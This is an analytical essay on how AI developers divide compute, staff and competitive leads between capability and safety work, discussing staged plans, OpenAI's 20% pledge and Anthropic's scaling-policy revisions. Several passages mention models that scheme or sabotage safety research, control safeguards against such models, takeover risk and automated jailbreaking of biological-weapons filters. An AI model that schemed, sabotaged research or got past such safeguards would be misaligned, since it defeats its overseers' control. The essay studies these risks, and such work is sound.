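A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers also wait longer for better models and the world spends longer at each level of danger.

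The better source of compute depends on how much customers will gain once the company gets through this period of rapid progress. If they will gain a lot, delay does a lot of harm, so the company should take the compute from what it uses to serve customers. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well.

In Gan's baseline, customers fund the safety work and the company does it early. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers either figure by less than one percentage point. This small difference should interest companies that want to improve safety without slowing down, but a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

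The model's inputs include the starting probabilities and the rate at which compute turns into safety knowledge. That rate is probably the weakest part of the model, since nobody has measured it for the dangers that worry people most. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing to fixed shares before it knows how well safety research will work, as long as that research doesn't also advance capabilities. But safety research often does advance capabilities. For example, Greenblatt and Larsen want to train models to reason better about questions whose answers are hard to check, because safety research needs this skill, and they acknowledge that this is capability research.

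### What staged plans recommend

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) gives rules of thumb for a responsible developer. Until AI speeds up AI research about threefold, the developer should keep scaling up its models and put most of its safety resources into preparation, mainly raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building very strong security. Very little effort should go into making current models safer for its own sake.

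This fits Ord's advice closely, apart from the security work, which is included because it takes years. It also depends on a trigger that is hard to observe, and a company that measures the threefold speed-up late will keep preparing for a stage that has already begun.

Anthropic may already have reached the end of Plan C's preparation phase, which comes when researchers' output has tripled. METR estimated that the company's rate of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. If so, its researchers' output may already have tripled. Clymer's rule may still apply to developers further behind for a year or more.

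Plan C has separate divisions of effort for preparation and for the phase after it, mitigation and elicitation. Both divide safety research among the same six areas:

- control, meaning safeguards that hold even if a model is working against the company
- misalignment analogies, for studying scheming
- getting useful safety work out of AI systems, and making them fit to take over at the handoff
- other science, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model
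- buying time, for example by helping governments to verify an agreement
- measuring and demonstrating capabilities, so that outsiders understand the situation

Effort moves towards the handoff as the second phase goes on. Buying time also becomes a higher priority once AI can do much of that work. The roadmap gives a low-confidence guess that, within misalignment analogies, half of the value comes from models that start scheming more or less naturally, a third from looser analogies, and a sixth from models that researchers train to act like schemers. According to the roadmap, the emphasis will probably shift to whichever turns out best, and probably no one can predict which that will be.

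The second division relies on the roadmap's estimate (an exponent of 0.6) that safety research will speed up less than AI research in general. Safety questions are less clear and their answers are harder to check, so AI helps less with them. However, safety research probably gains more from extra labour than capability research does, because it depends less on compute.

It also assumes that the American government can be persuaded to act aggressively against less careful developers. Greenblatt and Larsen call this plausible but not necessarily what they expect. If the assumption proves false, much of the effort spent on buying time is wasted, so a clear refusal from the government should trigger a revision of how effort is divided.

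The roadmap briefly considers a more drastic way to move effort between stages, in which the company would stop control research early, hope that its models weren't scheming, and use the freed resources to prepare for the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might make sense in a desperate situation, if scheming seems fairly unlikely before the handoff. It is a bad choice for a company with other options, because scheming models could sabotage the research that the freed resources were meant for.

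Governments could also divide effort in stages. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States define now when automated AI research would pose severe risks. Past that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they chose early steps that would have few downsides if the danger never comes.

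### A two-stage example

A small calculation shows how sensitive these divisions are. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between an early stage and a later one. The benefit in each stage grows with the square root of the effort, so four times the effort does twice as much good. Later labour is three times as productive because AI helps, which matches the roadmap's average for the second phase. If *e* is early effort, *l* is later effort, *a* is the productivity of later labour and *p* is the chance that the later stage is usable at all, the expected benefit is:

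√e + p × √(a × l)

At the best split, one more unit of effort does the same amount of good in either stage. This happens when l/e, the ratio of later to early effort, equals p² × a. If the later stage is certain to be usable, the ratio is 3, so 75 units go to the later stage and 25 to the early one.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the later stage will be usable, because a competitor might catch up first, the trigger might fire too late, or the AI systems might turn out to be untrustworthy. The ratio falls to 0.75 and the later stage gets only 43 units, so changing this one assumption moves about a third of the budget.

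| Chance that the later stage is usable | Later labour 2 times as productive | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67 units | 75 units | 83 units |
| 75% | 53 units | 63 units | 74 units |
| 50% | 33 units | 43 units | 56 units |
| 25% | 11 units | 16 units | 24 units |

The chance that AI will be usable for safety research matters more than its productivity because the formula squares that chance. Planners would learn more by asking whether they will get to use AI than by arguing, as they tend to, about how much it will speed up the research.

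Moderate mistakes in the split reduce the benefit only slightly. A developer that saves 75 of its 100 units when the chance is really 50% gets a benefit of 12.5, about 5% less than the 13.2 from the best split. Saving all 100 units gives only 8.7, a loss of about a third. It is therefore more important to avoid putting all the effort into one stage than to find the exact split.

The square root is an assumption. With the more sharply diminishing returns that Cook and Corlouer chose for research, the later stage gets 62 units if it is certain to be usable and 37 if the chance is 50%. If returns barely diminish, with doubled effort giving 1.74 times the benefit, the later stage gets 99 units if it is certain to be usable and 72 if the chance is 50%. In each case, reducing the chance to 50% moves at least a quarter of the budget away from the later stage.

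The example also assumes that the threefold gain needs no preparation, but it may. Suppose instead that later labour starts out no more productive than early labour, and every early unit adds 0.08 to the multiplier, so that 25 early units produce the threefold gain. Even if the later stage is certain to be usable, the best split now gives it 43 units and puts 57 into preparation. This is the best argument for Clymer's rule, but it depends on early work making later work more productive. Building good tests might do that, while only fixing today's models doesn't.

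### How political will changes the answer

The chance that the later stage is usable depends heavily on how much companies and governments are willing to do. Greenblatt assigns an amount of time to each of the five plans.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The American government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
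| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company tries to reduce the risk | No dedicated lead, and limited compute |
| E | Hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort | None |

Under Plan A, there is time to do research in sequence, so most of it can wait. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China. The early effort should go mostly into getting such a deal and making it verifiable, because without it there won't be a decade in which to do the research.

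Some projects make sense only with that much time. One is whole brain emulation, running a human mind on a computer so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is three to five years, even with a huge effort and help from powerful AI. Emulation would be very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C, so a company with a six-month lead should put almost no effort into it.

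Under Plan C, the company can choose when to start the pause, but only while it has a lead. It needs its tests, security and methods for using AI researchers ready on the first day, because it can't spend two months of a six-month pause building them. Most of the safety research itself can happen during the pause.

Under Plan D, the safety team can't make the company pause and has to get what research it can from the models with little compute. Greenblatt and Larsen note that the team may have to wait for more capable models before it can finish even basic work on the handoff. The team should prepare methods that need few resources and that other people at the company will accept, since it can't count on anyone making sacrifices later. Under Plan E, there is hardly any effort to divide, and the best use of time is to persuade people to care.

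In the two-stage example, if the chance of a usable later stage were 90% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, the later stage would get 71 units under Plan A and 16 under Plan D. Both percentages are illustrative, but two sensible teams could divide their effort this differently without disagreeing about AI.

Political will can also change, partly through the effort people put into changing it. By Greenblatt's estimates, takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, so moving one percentage point of probability from E to A reduces the overall risk by about 0.7 points. Greenblatt still concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, which puts much of the responsibility on AI companies' staff and leaders.

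A leading company could also give up its lead completely. It would stop improving its models, let competitors overtake it, and put everything into safety research that it could pass on to whoever reached the handoff first. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt the eventual leader would use the research well, and they expect chief executives to refuse.

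## What makes resources move when the plan changes?

A developer's people, computing power and money are usually committed to other work by the time it revises its plan. A board can approve a reallocation in an afternoon, but carrying it out means taking engineers off work that customers are waiting for, and the managers who lose those engineers will have good arguments against it.

### Why budgets stay where they are

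Because staff are specialised, an engineer who has spent three years making pretraining faster can't immediately replace an interpretability researcher, and somebody on the safety team has to stop work to teach the newcomer. A transfer may slow both teams down for the first few weeks. A developer can accept this slowdown early by training people for the next stage before any trigger fires, perhaps by sending them for a month each year to the team they would join. Some skills also carry over better than others. For example, people who design practice tasks for models already know how a careless task teaches a model to cheat.

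Compute is hard to move because developers sign contracts for it years ahead and need customers' money to pay for it. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin lists $500 billion of compute deals among his reasons to doubt the company's caution. A developer that has promised customers a reliable service can't easily divert the chips that run it in the week a trigger fires.

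The remedy is to authorise the transfer in advance. A board could vote in January that if a particular trigger fires, the safety teams get another 5% of research compute the next day. The company would mark enough jobs as interruptible to free that compute, so the reserve would do useful work in the meantime. Money is simpler, because a company can leave part of the budget unassigned. Either reserve will look wasteful in every quarter when no trigger fires, and product teams will ask for it, so the board also has to decide who may draw on it and for what.

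Sunk costs are a subtler obstacle. Suppose a company has spent $300 million on a training run and needs $100 million more to finish. The $300 million is gone either way, but managers who point to it aren't entirely irrational, because the company can now get a finished model for only $100 million. The best time to stop a run is therefore before it starts, so a plan should include reviews just before large commitments. Anthropic's recent delay at least came before pretraining began.

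Finally, teams often judge the evidence that their own funding depends on. The safety team does this as much as the head of research does, and it has an interest in finding that its favourite threat is real. It would help to have an official who runs neither the safety team nor the research team and can move resources without their consent.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its responsible scaling officer, whose duties under the company's scaling policy include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Sam McCandlish currently holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is a co-founder, so he presumably gets a hearing when he asks for engineers. But overseeing an allocation gives him less power than controlling a budget would, and he also leads much of the safety work, so he isn't neutral about how much it deserves.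 The post would be stronger if the officer could reassign a fixed allowance, say 50 staff and 5% of research compute for 60 days, and justify the decision to the board afterwards.

### A pilot that saves months

A small early project can be worth far more than it costs, even if the developer will probably never need the full version. Suppose a developer might one day have to move its most sensitive research onto an isolated network. The full system costs $40 million and takes ten months to build, and each month of delay to the research costs another $20 million. A $2 million pilot now would cut the later build to six months, because the engineers would meet the awkward problems early.

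The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will need the network.

| Choice now | Total cost if the network is needed | Total cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full system | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Run the pilot | $162 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Do nothing | $240 million | $0 | $24 million |

The pilot is the cheapest choice. It costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of saving four months, worth $80 million, so the expected saving is $8 million. The pilot has option value because the developer pays a little now to make a later choice cheaper, and remains free not to make it. On these numbers, the pilot is best when the chance of needing the network is between 2.5% and about 24%. Below that range the developer should do nothing, and above it should build the whole system at once.

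For a developer with a lead to protect, the benefit of a shorter build is greater than the dollar figures suggest. A company eight months ahead of its nearest rival would be overtaken before it finished a ten-month build, but would still be two months ahead after a six-month one. At the growth rate METR reported in November, the shorter build also cuts the necessary safety buffer from a factor of nearly 7 to about 3.2.

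The calculation assumes that the pilot finishes before the trigger fires and that its lessons carry over to the full system. A pilot can also be useful when its results are discouraging. Anthropic has been running a pilot much like this example, a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reports that early discussions left the company sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It finished the first phase anyway, spending most of its effort running real workloads in the prototype to measure the loss in productivity. A plan that counted on isolated networks for 2027 would need rewriting after a finding like that, and it is much better to learn this from a prototype than during an emergency.

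### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety went badly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

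OpenAI replied that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after a group of senators asked about the pledge, Altman said the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

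It is hard to show that OpenAI broke the pledge, because nobody had said when the compute was due. One of Kahn's sources did not know whether the team was supposed to get 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The pledged amount was also a share of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If a developer's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's supply is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the supply the year after.

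Altman's version fixes the second problem by tying the share to current resources, but it covers much more work. Monitoring is safety work, for example, and the monitoring that OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face breach used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company could therefore meet much of the 20% through monitoring, without giving a research team any more chips.

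Such a pledge would be easier to enforce if it specified an amount for each quarter, the team that receives it, and an official outside the team's chain of command who can release it. Someone also needs to publish the total. Leike's team had a public promise and two senior leaders, one a co-founder of the company, but apparently these weren't enough to enforce the pledge.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

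By contrast, Anthropic's scaling policy has since February 2026 required the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. The company hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments to cooperate and that may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted version.

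The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will openly grade itself against them. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has few real commitments left if even its "commitments" can change. The policy's lead drafter partly answers this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts. Both can be right, because a binding rule reliably moves people to the work it requires, even when that work no longer justifies the staff.

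The table combines the current list with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has finished or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started by 2 April; Anthropic says it has broadly achieved the goals of both projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed |
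| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July; two new policy goals followed in October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
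| Keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for threats ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; extended to cover data centres |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders who earn bounties for getting past its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons (eight questions on each of three generations of filters) and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. Anthropic had set this target in February with only moderate confidence of reaching it, and reached it early.

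Anthropic's rule is to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. The first hard case came on 5 May, when Anthropic moved one moonshot project's deadline for an inventory of components and a first estimate of costs from 15 May to 30 September. It did so because it had decided to put the resources into strengthening security across the company, where it expected a greater safety benefit.

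That counts as a reallocation, and the company published its reason and met the new date. But an outsider can't tell whether moving people delayed the original project or it was going to be late anyway, particularly with ten days left. Announcing the decision when it was made, and saying how many people moved, would remove most of the doubt. The resources also came from another safety project, and moving them out of product or capability work would have been a harder test.

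Anthropic's results on the constitution goal were more mixed. It kept the public document up to date and published alignment assessments of its models. It tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It also set up a check on samples of its training data, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a sensible decision, and many organisations would have kept the check running for appearance's sake. The shortfall in testing is more concerning, because Anthropic had rated its confidence in that part of the goal as high.

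Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. This left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of its four areas. Keeping the unfinished testing as a smaller goal with a new date would have fitted the rule better.

Anthropic's own example of a successful forcing function is the set of level 3 protections it activated for Claude Opus 4. Under the policy at the time, a model that needed these protections could not be released without them. When a release depends on safety work, product teams want that work finished too. Most of the Roadmap's goals have nothing comparable depending on them.

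The dates are another weakness. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. The target for strengthening security across the company is July. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, three of the main goals were still open. A developer could agree beforehand that a trigger brings the related deadlines forward by a set number of months and frees the staff needed to meet them.

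### What moved after the November threshold decision

Much larger transfers followed on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting a major new algorithm, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and can be monitored.

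These people came from the teams that make models more capable, a kind of transfer that had not appeared in the Roadmap's record. Including team leaders also matters, because managers who have to give up staff seldom volunteer their best people. The figures don't include the size of the original teams or the length of the transfers. The length matters because moving a hundred people for two years would change the company, while moving them for six weeks would only be a loan.

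There is little evidence that meeting the threshold caused the transfers, although they were announced 20 days after the filing that declared it met. Amodei's stated reason was that the company now required "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models. McCandlish had already promised new safety and security steps on 5 November, five days before the filing, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. Perhaps the same internal evidence led to both the declaration and the transfers. Either way, the policy did not specify how many people should move when the threshold was met, so the leaders had to decide.

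Compute figures could show whether the change lasts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in the week from 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company considers these estimates conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

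Neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured. Both figures also predate the transfers by four months. But Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly. If 100 more people are working on safety in early 2027 and the share of compute is still 6%, they may be short of chips, as Leike's team was.

### Spending a lead on a pause

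The hardest resource to move is a lead over competitors. A company can take back engineers or chips if a transfer turns out to be a mistake, but it can't recover the months it spent on a pause. The chief executive also has to explain the loss to staff, customers and investors who may have chosen the company because it was ahead.

Some decisions that look like pauses sacrifice less than a delay to pretraining does. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of its researchers' safety concerns. A company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue but may still be able to use the model in its own research, whereas delaying pretraining slows the company's progress.

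Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. The real loss is probably smaller because other research continues. But RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, noted that moving researchers away from capabilities also sets a company back. The reassignment could take more of the lead than the delay, since it slows capability research for as long as it lasts.

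WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the idea that shareholders will punish any pause.

**Who decides.** Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer can order a pause, and since April the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks fit. Continuing can require more approval than pausing. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a good rule because any company in a race could make that argument.

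Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead ends once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The policy commits it to delay in only one other situation. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must do at least as well before continuing. Plan C is mostly about a careless rival a few months behind. Neither commitment covers that situation, so the policy leaves the decision to the leaders' judgement.

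Leaders have to know roughly how far ahead they are, but a company can't see its rivals' unreleased models. An evaluator that works inside several companies could help. METR already evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others without payment, although it accepts access and free use of the models. It could perhaps tell a board whether the lead was more than three months without revealing anything else. The companies would have to agree, and their lawyers might well object.

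They also need a list of work that the pause will make possible, with some reason to think it will succeed in time. A pause with no such list wastes the lead. The stated purposes of Anthropic's delay are to protect the next model's weights and to improve its alignment. Third, they need evidence that continuing would be dangerous enough to justify the loss. This requirement is likely to be the most disputed, because the people who built the model will usually have a plausible account of why it is safe.

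Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies to scale past Plan C's stopping point, and probably past the level at which they can still control their models. Chief executives push hard to stay ahead, and the stopping point is unclear enough that a company can always decide it hasn't reached it yet. It also comes when the models are doing more valuable work than ever, so companies have the most to lose by stopping. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the same companies to make the handoff too late, out of a misplaced wish to keep people involved.

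Every leader will also hear the argument that if we stop, somebody worse will win and won't use our safety methods. Greenblatt and Larsen take it seriously but warn that it may be self-serving. They add that it leaves out a benefit of stopping, which is that a company that gives up something valuable shows governments and competitors that it believes its own warnings. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company has sometimes made real sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice.

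A board can make a pause more likely by setting its terms while the company's lead is still hypothetical. It might agree that the company will pause for one month at the stopping point, then renew the pause monthly as long as an outside estimate puts the lead above two months. The company would keep those two months for the period after the handoff. Pausing one month at a time limits the damage if the lead was smaller than everyone thought, but it also gives the chief executive a new chance to end the pause every month, with the nearest rival a month closer each time. The board could therefore require a vote to end the pause early but not to continue it.

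## How can a justified revision be told from a lowered standard?

A board that agrees the terms of a pause in advance can also vote to change them, and sometimes it should. Nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026, so a developer that never revised its plan would now be following bad ones. But if a developer drops each rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, its staff, rivals and regulators have no reason to rely on the rest. The developer publishes both kinds of change the same way, as a new version of the document.

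### Why developers break promises they meant to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build houses there anyway because they expect the government to protect them later. They are right, because once the houses exist, building the defences is the better choice. The government has learned nothing new and still wants the same things, but the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best action.

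An AI developer can get into the same position. Suppose it promises in January to withhold its next model unless the safeguards are ready. Staff have a 90% chance of finishing the safeguards in time if they believe the promise, because nobody wants to hold up the release, and a 50% chance if they don't. Withholding the model would cost the company $1 billion. Releasing it without the safeguards would cost $300 million on average, in damage, lawsuits and lost trust.

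If the company is sure to keep its promise, the expected cost is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. Without a promise, the expected cost is 50% of $300 million, or $150 million. So in January, the company does better to make the promise and intend to keep it. But if the safeguards are late, the company saves $700 million in December by breaking the promise. Staff can work this out in January, so they don't believe the promise, and the chance of finishing on time stays at 50%.

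One test of a revision is whether the developer has learned something that would have led the people who wrote the rule to write it differently. If the only change is that the rule has become burdensome, the developer is lowering its standard. The developer could apply this test by showing the new evidence to people who don't know which model is awaiting release and asking them what the rule should be.

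Making the promise stricter doesn't remove the temptation to avoid an expensive response, because a developer that can't change the response still gains by finding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers do feel this pressure.

### What Anthropic promised and what it replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level were late.

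Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always included an exception to its requirements, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the American government for regulation.

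Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) has two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its level 3 protections and publishing regular Risk Reports. The second gives recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list on its own. The revision did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

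Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong future requirements and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what competitors do, which Anthropic usually can't see. Without that information, the old policy still required the strong safeguards, while the new one doesn't.

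### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 because he thought the original design was flawed. He writes that neither a new danger from current models nor new disappointment about regulation prompted it.

One flaw was the assumption that models would clearly cross a line. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. Longer studies haven't shown that the risk is high either, and by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky once imagined a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a warning to persuade governments, but he now thinks that was a mistake.

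The old policy also risked distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had reached the higher biology or research levels, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked these abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

The required safeguards were also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and RAND describes the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could either gamble on long shots or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. Anthropic says it could also have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

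Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a unilateral pause by Anthropic would help. He expects that some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and that outsiders would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out such a pause in future, but he has very little confidence that anyone can specify the right conditions for one now.

The rewrite only partly passes the test above. The discovery that the thresholds were ambiguous justifies replacing a yes-or-no judgement with a published argument about risk. The argument against pausing unilaterally was much older. In 2023 METR had already warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and had suggested an escape clause for that situation. The change since then was that the prospects for regulation had become far worse. That counts as new information, but by Karnofsky's own account it wasn't recent.

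Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

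A later event supports both sides. Version 3.0's research threshold came from the old policy's upper research level, which Karnofsky says would have required a pause or slowdown. In November, Zinner reported, Anthropic declared that it had met a revised form of this threshold, based on a forecast. The company might well have been slower to declare this if a pause had followed automatically, which supports Karnofsky's argument about candour. But Anthropic had removed the pause requirement less than nine months before the declaration, which supports the other side.

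### The people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz accepts that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that people made decisions based on the promise, and he argues that a company that breaks a promise should lose some trust even when breaking it is the right choice. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, which he considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

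A commenter on Karnofsky's post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some of the people he argued with also assumed that Anthropic could protect its models from state-backed hackers because it had committed to doing so. As a result, they saw more point in racing China than if they had expected China to steal the weights.

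Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose earlier comments were part of the dispute, replied that he had been explaining what the policy required, and that it did set clear conditions for a pause. He added that the approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses its right to amend the privacy policy and shares them.

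The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic did warn in its policy that competitors' behaviour might lead it to loosen its requirements. But in February Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy, not that exception. As far as is publicly known, no competitor had met the exception's conditions by then. Karnofsky concedes that the policy gave people the wrong impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

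Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception applied when another developer had crossed a dangerous threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross one. In the new policy, Anthropic addresses this mainly by promising to delay when it is clearly ahead, but it will rarely have the evidence about competitors that this promise requires.

Less careful companies could misuse the same flexibility. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write good reports, but argues that no leading company would have paused for long because of such a policy, and that outsiders can compare the reports. That comparison helps only if someone makes it and the companies care about the result.

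### The promise to define the next level first

An earlier change attracted much less attention. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define level 4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached level 3. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards.

Anthropic's reason, given in the policy's changelog, was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but it has since dropped that promise too. The shorter version history on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

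Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the omission on the day of the release. An Anthropic spokesperson first told the publication that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for level 4. That was correct, but the early-warning tests were still missing.

The reason for this change is respectable, since biology and AI research need not become dangerous at the same time, but the timing and disclosure were poor. A reader of the website would have learned that Anthropic had added a commitment, but not that it had removed a more demanding one.

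Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days before the release. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the biology threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is plausible, but it would have been equally so a year earlier. Karnofsky writes that some people at the company had believed they were aiming to stop even sophisticated employees, and that this was unrealistic in the time they had. The change therefore looks more like a lowered standard than a response to a discovery, although the new standard may have been the right one from the start.

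### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers now say in advance that a rival's conduct may change their own requirements. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

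Stelling and colleagues found related provisions in Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the existence of a similar model can be enough to keep Meta's model below the threshold. Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

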